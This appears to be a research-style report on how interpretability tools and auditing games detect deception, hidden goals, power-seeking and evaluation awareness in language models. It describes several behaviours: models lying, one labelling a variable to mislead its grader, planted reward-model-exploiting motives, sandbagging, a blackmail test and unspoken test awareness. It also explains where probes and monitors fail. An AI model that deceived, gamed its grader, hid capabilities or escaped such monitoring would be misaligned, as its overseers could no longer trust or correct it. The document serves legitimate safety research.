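In one widely used test, a model is told that it is a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, but also described its ramrod posture and professional calm, as if writing a scene in a novel. When researchers showed it prompts from this test and asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If a probe doesn't flag an answer like this as deceptive, it may have missed a lie, or it may be right because the model was writing fiction.

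Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. In the first case, "I am Qwen" is probably closer to an honest mistake than a lie, though a researcher who knew only that the statement was false would label it deception.

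Even simple labels can be wrong. In one part of Liars' Bench, a model counts as lying if it normally gets a multiple-choice question right but gets it wrong when the user seems to intend harm. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the questions, and its answer differed from the one marked correct in 34 percent of the cases labeled as lies.

Researchers can try to avoid these problems by training a model to have a secret, but then they have to show that it has one and hasn't just learned to recite a denial. Cooney and colleagues did this partly with indirect tests. A model trained to believe that the user was a woman chose the feminine "allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. Across such tests, the better of their two base models behaved as if it held the belief 78 percent of the time.

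Any method that confirms a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detector, so the test can include only lies that some existing method can expose. The researchers acknowledge that a detector's score on these lies may therefore overstate how well it would catch lies that no existing method can expose.

Real incidents avoid some of the artificiality. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five frontier models took banned shortcuts in AISI's security tests and, when asked about it, described this as wrong less than half the time. But a model that denies cheating may be mistaken about the rules rather than lying. Mythos 5's false assurances to a software developer look like a clearer case of deception, but even then researchers needed follow-up experiments to find out what was behind the model's excuses.

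#### The reply: look for lies first

Wang and colleagues probably offer the best reply to Smith, Chughtai and Nanda. Researchers can set aside intent and look for statements that the model believes to be false. For many facts, they can establish what the model believes by asking in many different ways and checking that the answers agree. A lie detector will also flag fiction and requested wrong answers, but a developer who knows the context can ignore those. In an audit, where the developer needs the model's honest answer, any statement the model believes to be false is worth investigating.

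Smith and colleagues think this approach is promising but that role-play and changing beliefs are still problems. It works well for facts such as capitals and chemical symbols, but less well for the questions developers most want to ask, such as whether the model has a hidden goal, because no independent fact settles what the model believes about itself. Wang and colleagues had this problem with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers. They couldn't be sure how well it understood its own goal, and their probes were poor at detecting its lies.

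*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) gives another reason for optimism. A model could learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked if it is misaligned. But a model that deceives people only when it won't get caught, and keeps its story consistent, probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth. If so, the most dangerous deception may leave clearer traces than the simple lies in current tests.

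This is plausible, but the traces may still differ from one deception to the next. AISI still lists it as an open problem whether there are "universal lying mechanisms" that a model must use to deceive. Smith and colleagues' point is that nobody can show that current probes work on strategic deception, and a developer is unlikely to delay a valuable release because of a detector with no record of detecting it. They don't claim that the probes will fail.

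Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors are far from supporting a claim such as "there is at least a 95 percent chance that this model does not believe it has goal G". They think detectors could still be useful alongside other methods.

### Power-seeking

Power-seeking is harder to detect than lying because it shows in a pattern of actions rather than a single statement. It is a tendency to gain or keep more control over computers, money, information or people than a task requires. Suppose an agent asks for administrator access, saves a password, starts a second server and sets its own program to restart automatically. Any of these steps could be routine engineering work. They amount to power-seeking if the agent takes them to become harder to control, but its activations at each step might mostly represent passwords and servers rather than that purpose.

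A tendency to deceive or seek power may not correspond to any single pattern inside a model. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program need not contain anything that represents "discovered attack", because each one may result from its search for good moves. The researchers don't think language models work exactly like this. Still, a model that efficiently pursued many different goals could similarly end up collecting power without containing anything that represents power-seeking.

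Goals are also hard to confirm. People usually infer an animal's beliefs by assuming that it wants food, safety or a mate. With a language model, they often don't know what it believes or what it wants, if it wants anything. Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown turned out to be mostly confusion about its instructions. Nanda told Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours podcast host, that Gemini let the shutdown happen even after the researchers said they would delete it and replace it with a better model. If the researchers had labelled the first runs "self-preservation" and trained a probe on them, the probe might have detected confusing instructions instead.

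Asking a model whether it seeks power doesn't settle whether it does. Cooney and colleagues questioned a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had a hidden goal unrelated to world domination. It answered yes when asked if it had a secret objective to take over the world, but no when asked if it had a hidden goal to gain power over humanity. The unmodified Llama also answered falsely that it had a hidden objective. This may be a weakness of an older model, since two newer Qwen models gave far fewer false confessions on a related set of questions.

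#### Persona directions

The nearest thing to a measurement of character is a *persona direction*. Al Zami and colleagues had models play deceptive and honest characters, answering the same 30 questions each time, and averaged the activations for each character *p* to get a list of numbers **v**ₚ. They then subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one:

**d** = average of **v**ₚ over deceptive characters − average of **v**ₚ over honest characters

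A new answer scores higher the further its activations point along **d**. The method needs no labelled lies, so in principle researchers could also apply it to power-hungry and contented characters.

The results for deception were mixed. On three of four models, the direction transferred to new kinds of lies better than probes trained on a single dataset. But the researchers also compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers from Llama that all read "I do not know the answer." None of the persona directions separated the lies from the honest answers better than a random direction might, because they had mostly been detecting the wording of a denial. A different direction, built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, separated these lies from the honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third.

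A direction for power-hungry characters would probably have a similar weakness. It might respond to a speech about ruling the world but not to an agent quietly collecting passwords. None of these experiments measured power-seeking itself. A single answer also might not reveal a plan that unfolds over several days.

Cooney and colleagues suggest that a model pursuing a sophisticated plan across many separate tasks may need to be aware of its goal in all of them, which would give researchers repeated chances to detect that goal. But they think a model could probably have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it, even if the model were honest.

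### Whether "deception" is too coarse a label

Cammarata expects deceptive behaviour to be made up of smaller pieces, which might be as small as one neuron he found, described in a passage quoted by thezvi. It tracks the righteousness somebody feels when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. He says that neurons for feelings and social cues like this are among the most common he has found.

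If models work with concepts this narrow, deceiving someone may not correspond to any single part of the model. Denying knowledge, staying in character, flattering a user and hiding a mistake could each involve a different combination of parts, some of which the model also uses when it is being honest. This would help explain why a probe trained on one kind of lie so often fails on another.

Some evidence points the other way. The probe that held up across 15 characters and the one that worked in five languages suggest that models represent the falsity of a statement in a fairly general way. Falsity is a broad concept, yet a single direction seems to capture much of it. But both results are about false statements, not an intention to mislead, and AISI lists separating the two as another open problem. Cammarata's argument is therefore stronger for strategic deception than for lying about facts,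 and probably strongest for power-seeking.

A probe could still work if he is right about the parts, because it adds up thousands of activations and so can combine many small signals. Its training examples would have to include every important combination, though, and researchers can't collect examples of a kind of deception nobody has thought of. Mapping the network first, as Cammarata proposes, might reveal such combinations, but someone would still have to recognise them as deceptive.

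## Translating a model's internal states into plain language

Translating a model's activations into ordinary sentences could reveal faults that nobody had thought to build a probe for. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), an Anthropic tool that attempts this. It is the closest thing yet to a scan that people can read. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes NLAs as common in audits of models before release, and its examples come from Anthropic.

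### How the translation works

An NLA translates one activation at a time. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one word-piece. The NLA consists of two more copies of the model. The *verbalizer* turns the list into a short text, and the *reconstructor* estimates the list from the text alone. Researchers can't grade the text directly because nobody knows the correct translation of an activation, so they check whether the text contains enough information to rebuild the numbers.

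The researchers give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and insert the activation into it where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer then describes the activation in four or five short passages. The reconstructor, a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads this description. A final learned step converts the reconstructor's activation at the end of the text into a guess at the original activation.

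If **h** is the activation, *z* the description and AR(*z*) the reconstructor's guess, training minimises

E‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖²

This is the same kind of reconstruction error as in a sparse autoencoder, with E meaning the average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

1 − E‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖² / E‖**h** − **h̄**‖²

Here **h̄** is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if always outputting the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA scores 0.7.

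For the first stage of training, the researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The summaries are one model's guesses about another, and the researchers accept that using them introduces unknown biases.

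Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start. Without the warm start, some early runs drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved, because the formula doesn't reward readable English. The researchers checked the finished NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

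### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The formula rewards a description for picking out the right activation, whether or not the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine an activation that occurs around words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Suppose the verbalizer's description includes these words and a statement that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, the score would hardly change if the statement were instead that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

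*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It compared pairs of descriptions by how closely the reconstructor could rebuild the true activation from each. The NLA's own description gave a closer reconstruction than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It did so in only 60 percent of comparisons with copies of itself that had one claim falsified, which is not clearly better than guessing in a sample of 35 conversations. The reconstructor normally missed the true activation by about 22 degrees. Falsifying a claim added 0.06 degrees to this error, while substituting another conversation's description added almost 24.

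Denamganaï treated the NLA's own description as the true one, but that description may also contain false claims. If the original claim was false, the reconstructor's failure to favor it was not an error. The tiny change in angle is therefore better evidence than the 60 percent, because it shows how little any single claim affects the score.

Training does encourage true claims somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and found that removing a true claim worsened reconstruction more than removing a false one. But the difference was noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

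The four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models did worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of their claims. When Lek, Xia and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage was about somebody's real name, but the names it contained were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two surnames look a little like Grizzell, which may have been close enough for the reconstructor.

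An unsupported claim can still be true, because a model can represent things that its text doesn't mention, and the tool is meant to find them. The descriptions were also informative enough that another model, seeing only the description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Lek and colleagues changed the reward so that a description had to help a model remove noise from an activation instead of rebuilding it from nothing. This slowed the growth in unsupported claims and kept most of the descriptions' usefulness.

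Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA descriptions can reveal things a model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a book's period, an essay writer's native language and a blogger's age. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text.

### Two cases from Claude Opus 4.6

The score can't show that a description is true, so researchers need other evidence. For example, they can edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

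Asked to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that Opus had planned the rhyme before starting the line. But the verbalizer that wrote the description is also a capable language model, and it might have detected only the carrot in the activation and inferred the rabbit.

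The researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

**Δ** = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then added **Δ**, scaled to a chosen strength, to Opus's real activation at the line break. When the strength was high enough, Opus stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with one rebuilt from the edited description didn't change the rhyme.

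This is good evidence that the description had picked up something Opus was using to choose its rhyme. But the edit had also put the word "mouse" into the description, so **Δ** might simply have pushed Opus to say it. The evidence doesn't support the rest of the description, which quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt.

A further experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, while its instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered Opus with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the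 instructions would respond the same way. The underlying behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The other case began with a known fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. One such message mentioned vodka, but the word did not seem to cause the switch. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They looked at five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before Opus started writing in it, and hardly ever to any other foreign language.

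Opus seemed to be guessing at users' "real" native language from faint clues. The researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts into English for training but left the answers untranslated. They searched the training data and found examples of this. This is the most convincing case study, because the faulty data exists whether or not one trusts the NLA. But as with the break-ins, the researchers already knew which transcripts to read.

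The NLA also helped interpret something that looked like deception. Opus calculated a sum as 491, ran it through a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492, and reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception at the answer itself but not in the words leading up to it. The researchers concluded that Opus had noticed the mismatch and hadn't been planning to mislead anyone. Circuit tracing supported part of this account by showing that Opus relied more on its earlier calculation than on the tool. A deception probe might have responded at the same moment without indicating the milder explanation.

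### Reading whether a model suspects a test

NLAs may be most useful for finding evaluation awareness that a model doesn't write down. In some runs of Anthropic's blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and gave no sign of suspicion in its reasoning. The NLA's descriptions still included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this kind of awareness in seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. For comparison, they used internal programming sessions at Anthropic and conversations that customers had agreed to let the company train on. They picked 50 random word-pieces from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another model then judged whether each description referred to a test. Two of the researchers marked 186 descriptions by hand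 and found that this grader agreed with them 97 percent of the time. The researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader marked at least one of its 50 descriptions as positive.

By this measure, awareness exceeded 5 percent in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, Opus never mentioned being in a test. Its written awareness exceeded 5 percent only in the blackmail evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports individual figures of 16 percent in a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1 percent in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

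The NLA also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions. Opus wasn't being tested in either, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the readings were understandable. The researchers treated this 4 percent as a rough level of background noise, but with only 50 sessions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 14 percent. The rule for counting transcripts also magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 description in 1,000, it would flag about 5 percent of transcripts. A score slightly over 5 percent on an evaluation is therefore weak evidence of awareness, though the 16 and 26 percent figures are much stronger evidence.

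The method can also miss awareness that is stated in the text. In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected less of it than appeared in Opus's written output. Sampling explains some of this gap. If a suspicion appears at 20 word-pieces in a response of 5,000, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them only about 18 percent of the time. But the researchers also read the activations next to the written suspicion and found no sign of it, which sampling can't explain.

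#### What the three manipulations establish

Nobody can observe what Opus believed, so the researchers changed things that should make it more or less suspicious and checked whether the NLA's readings moved in the same direction.

| Manipulation | Expected effect on the readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing evaluations with real use | Higher in evaluations | Higher in most evaluations |
| Steering the model towards or away from a pattern for being in a test | Higher or lower to match | As expected in all six evaluations |
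| Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower in all eleven evaluations, with several differences within noise |

Given these results, the NLA probably detects some difference between tests and real use that Opus often doesn't mention. The results don't measure how suspicious Opus was. A reading of 20 percent doesn't mean that Opus believed it was in a test 20 percent of the time, and the researchers recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions.

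It is less clear whether the NLA detects a *belief*. Šekrst and Geld point out that a pattern representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would pass all three checks. For example, the grader counted "consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but a student can recognise an exam-style question in a textbook without thinking that an exam is under way. The realism edits don't separate recognition from belief either. In one, the researchers turned a formal multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual message from someone who had just run an experiment, which changed both the format and the apparent purpose.

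The steering result has another weakness. The researchers built the steering pattern from a prompt that told the model it was being tested, so when the readings rose, the NLA may partly have been translating what they had just put in. The result is a useful check that the NLA works, but it reveals less about Opus's internal states without steering.

A developer could reasonably use the readings to choose the more realistic of two versions of a test. It would be much riskier to take a low reading as proof that the model thought a test was real.

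### Details, layers and cost

NLA descriptions are more reliable on themes than on details. The NLA's description of a text about Korean royal history was right about the subject but wrong that the text named a particular chronicle. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring word-pieces are more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm anything important by other methods.

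Descriptions of motives are harder to check. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True" to its program. The NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. Anyone reading the program could see that the label was false, but not why the model had added it. The NLA's measured error rates don't show how far to trust it on motives, because the researchers could only check its claims about the text.

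Longer training doesn't reliably help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the prose got steadily worse as training went on. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every score improved over the first 100 training steps, but some then fell while reconstruction kept improving. For instance, the NLA got worse at revealing the method a model had used to reach a maths answer.

Each of Anthropic's NLAs also reads a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the choice of layer can affect what it finds. Anthropic tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had deliberately been given a hidden motive to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. An NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned those biases as a general phenomenon, while one that read a later layer mentioned only particular habits that resulted from them.

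Bazzani and Mossing built an NLA for Qwen3-8B that read 28 layers at once, along with a summary of earlier positions in the text. They finished its training with a short phase that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The new version did better on most of their tests. But when they applied the truth reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

Cost limits how many activations anyone can read. An NLA writes about 500 word-pieces for each activation, so reading every position in 10,000 transcripts of 10,000 word-pieces each would produce 50 billion word-pieces. Sampling 50 positions from each transcript would cut this to 250 million, which a large developer could probably afford, but would miss many brief thoughts. Averaging the activations over a longer stretch of text also saves money. Bazzani and Mossing found that this helped reveal internal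 signs, spread over a whole passage, that a model was making something up, but tended to hide a secret word that showed up mainly at one position.

### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

An *activation oracle* answers questions about activations instead of describing them freely. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of several models on about a million examples. These consisted of questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activation. An auditor can then give the oracle activations from a suspect model and ask, for instance, what that model's goal is.

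The oracles handled some questions quite unlike those in their training. For example, one set of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. But the oracles often guessed wrong, and because they weren't trained to express uncertainty, they answered even when they had little evidence.

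Asking a question also suggests an answer. If an auditor asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible "yes" without using the activation. An NLA description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple changes to a question's wording raised or lowered scores by up to 10 percent.

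Oracles are hard to evaluate as well. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can infer the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which an oracle given extra training doesn't report a particular concept even though the activation contains it.

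The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, has no second language model that could make things up. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the effect that a small change in an activation has on the model's final layer. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. For layer ℓ, they calculate

**J**ℓ = E[∂**h**(final, *t*′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, *t*)]

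where *t* is the position of the change and *t*′ is the same position or any later one. The average covers the positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by **J**ℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word-piece in its vocabulary. The top of the list contains the words that the activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared high on the lens's list just before the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Sonnet answered "Rugby". The blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5 used the same lens.

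The lens only works with concepts that fit into a single word-piece, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. At any moment, only about 25 of its patterns are meaningfully active. They never account for more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations, and the lens can't show most of what the model computes. But when the researchers suppressed these patterns, Sonnet lost most of its ability to reason silently through several steps, though it could still classify text. A list of words also leaves a lot to interpretation, since "trick" could mean that the model is tricking someone or that it has noticed someone else's trick.

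#### A test with a known answer

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found a way to check readings of evaluation awareness against an observable signal. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. When they told the model it was not in an evaluation, the symbol appeared in less than 1 percent of answers on every dataset they tried. They then used activations from before the symbol to predict whether it would appear.

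None of the methods the researchers tried was reliable. The median AUROC across four sets of prompts was 0.72 for the best version of the Jacobian lens, 0.66 for the best linear probe and 0.63 for the best activation oracle. On one of the four sets, none of these did clearly better than chance. The figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best of many versions.

The symbol mainly tracked exam-style questions and hardly responded to suspicious requests, so the result covers only one kind of recognition. The model may also have recognised some tests only after the point where the researchers took their readings. The researchers didn't test an NLA. Running one on this model would be a much better check than the three manipulations, because it would show how often the NLA is right about individual transcripts.

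### From single readings to the whole model

NLAs, oracles and the Jacobian lens all describe a model's state on one input. To judge a tendency from these readings, developers must choose inputs and generalise from them, as they do with behavioural tests. But the readings can provide more information from each input than behavioural tests do, because an NLA might reveal whether a model that behaved well suspected it was being tested.

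Some lasting faults might also show up on inputs that have little to do with them. Anthropic's researchers tried an NLA on the Haiku model with the hidden motive, using only nine prompts, some as general as "What is your hidden goal?" The descriptions mentioned biases in the scoring system and sometimes named the invented study from which the model had learned about them. This is the best evidence so far that a few readings can reveal something about a model as a whole, although auditing agents using an NLA found the motive in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts.

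But the fault was unusually easy to put into words, because the researchers had planted it with documents that described it in plain English. A tendency that developed by itself during training might have no name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that some information may be impossible to put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that the model can't describe.

An NLA may also be unable to reveal what a model *would* do in other circumstances. To test this, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct answer, then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the mark to find out whether the mark had caused the mistake. They then had another model try to work this out from the NLA's description alone. Its accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 training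 steps, and none of their changes to the NLA helped much. They also cite later work by Karvonen and others, in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in a different situation. If they are right, a better translator won't turn these tools into a whole-model scan. An NLA could still help developers decide which situations to try next, but they would have to run the model in those situations to find out what it does.

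## What audits have found, in planted faults and in real models

Researchers need a model whose fault they already know to find out whether an audit works. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked teams who didn't know the motive to investigate it, an exercise researchers call an *auditing game*. A month later, Amodei cited it as one of his main reasons for optimism. Several later tests of auditing tools use the same model or design.

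### A model that exploited its grader

During training, an automatic *reward model* often scores a language model's answers. The planted motive was to do whatever reward models score highly, even where their preferences are mistaken. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers made up a University of Oxford paper listing 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate. Others could hurt people, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was first trained on documents about this paper. It then learned to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why.

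An auditor who asked for an omelette recipe and got one with chocolate had found only a symptom. To win, the auditor had to work out that the chocolate, the missing medical advice and dozens of other oddities had the same cause.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. With so few teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent.

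It's also unclear how much interpretability contributed to the success. Anthropic later explained that its interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data behind it. When the company repeated the game with AI auditors, a sparse autoencoder helped if its training data included the fake documents, but not if researchers had trained it on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an autoencoder may amount to a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

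A developer can search its own training data, so this is still a useful way to find a fault. But the search could miss a natural fault if the data behind it is extremely rare, or if the fault doesn't come from any particular documents.

### AI auditors and the same hidden motive

A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, so in July 2025 Anthropic built AI agents to replace the human auditors. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data found the motive 13 percent of the time. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent.

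If ten independent agents each had a 13 percent chance of success, at least one would be right about 75 percent of the time, but pooling their reports would still require some way to recognise which one was right. The measured success rates may also be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic used this game both to develop the agents and to test them.

Anthropic built another agent that held hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

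In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the original game harder by withholding the training data from the auditor. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the faulty Haiku model and read its activations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). With the NLA, it found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without it, the auditor succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor got Haiku to put chocolate in a recipe, read the activations across the answer, and found descriptions of the behaviour as a case of known reward-model biases.

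This is good evidence that a tool can read a motive from a model without being trained on the documents that planted it, since the researchers trained the NLA only on generic text. However, they built it from a copy of the faulty model, so it started with some knowledge of the fake paper in its weights. The test is still fair, because a developer auditing a real model would build the NLA the same way.

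The grading also deserves some caution, because the researchers changed it in a way that favoured the kind of tool they were testing. They judged that an earlier grader gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to correct this. They calibrated the new grader against 22 reports that two of the researchers had marked by hand, then left it unchanged for all the runs, which is a reasonable procedure.

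The NLA added nothing when the auditor could search only the text from the first stage of training. The auditor usually searched for something like "reward model" and found the fake Oxford documents almost immediately. The auditor did worse when it could also search the later training data, because it assumed that the fault came from the later stages and spent its time there. The NLA did help in that case, mostly by helping the auditor connect the odd behaviours to their cause rather than find many more of them.

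A single audit with the tool still misses the motive roughly six times in seven. A developer could repeat the audit many times, but would need a way to tell correct reports from wrong ones without knowing the answer in advance.

### Fifty-six faulty models

Results from one planted fault may reflect that fault more than the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 faulty models by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours included constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of making up citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder method that showed it answers that kept the behaviour secret or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

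The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each faulty model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the model. With that tool, a helper model wrote many varied fragments of text, and the faulty model continued them outside its usual role as an assistant. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent. One made the faulty model write the user's next message, and the other supplied the opening words of the model's answer.

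White-box tools, which read or alter activations, did worse than these. Whether they helped at all depended on how the researchers had planted the fault:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools on the auditor's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Milder | Up from 40.2 to 46.9 percent |
| Example conversations | Milder | About the same |
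| Documents describing it | Stronger | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 percentage points |

The white-box tools were therefore most useful on the models that were easiest to audit. On the hardest type, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

A tool can make an auditor less successful by giving it false leads. Steering the faulty models towards honest answers cut the auditor's overall success rate to 22.3 percent. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

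In other cases the tool produced the right evidence but the auditor failed to use it. One faulty model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing programs that returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, an excellent clue, but the auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have understood the clue, so the benchmark probably underestimates how much white-box tools could help a better auditor.

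The white-box tools did help with some behaviours. One type of model criticised laws on AI but not laws on other subjects. With conversation alone, the auditor identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised the number to 8, and an activation oracle raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. None of the white-box tools helped with a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. But when that model had to write the user's messages, it kept inventing users from Anthropic. The auditor then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

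These comparisons are evidence against the view that white-box tools are better in general. They weaken the case for scanning less, because that case concerns models that can recognise an audit and control what they write. The benchmark's models had learned not to confess when questioned, but many could still reveal their planted faults when writing in a different role.

### Audits that include sound models

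Every model in *AuditBench* has a fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often auditors report faults in sound models. Two other tests included both faulty and sound models.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at AISI about *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its capabilities. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and another team had to identify those two. Using conversation, transcripts and deception probes, the second team classified only one model correctly. It flagged all three sound models and missed one of the faulty ones. When it could also train the models, it got two right.

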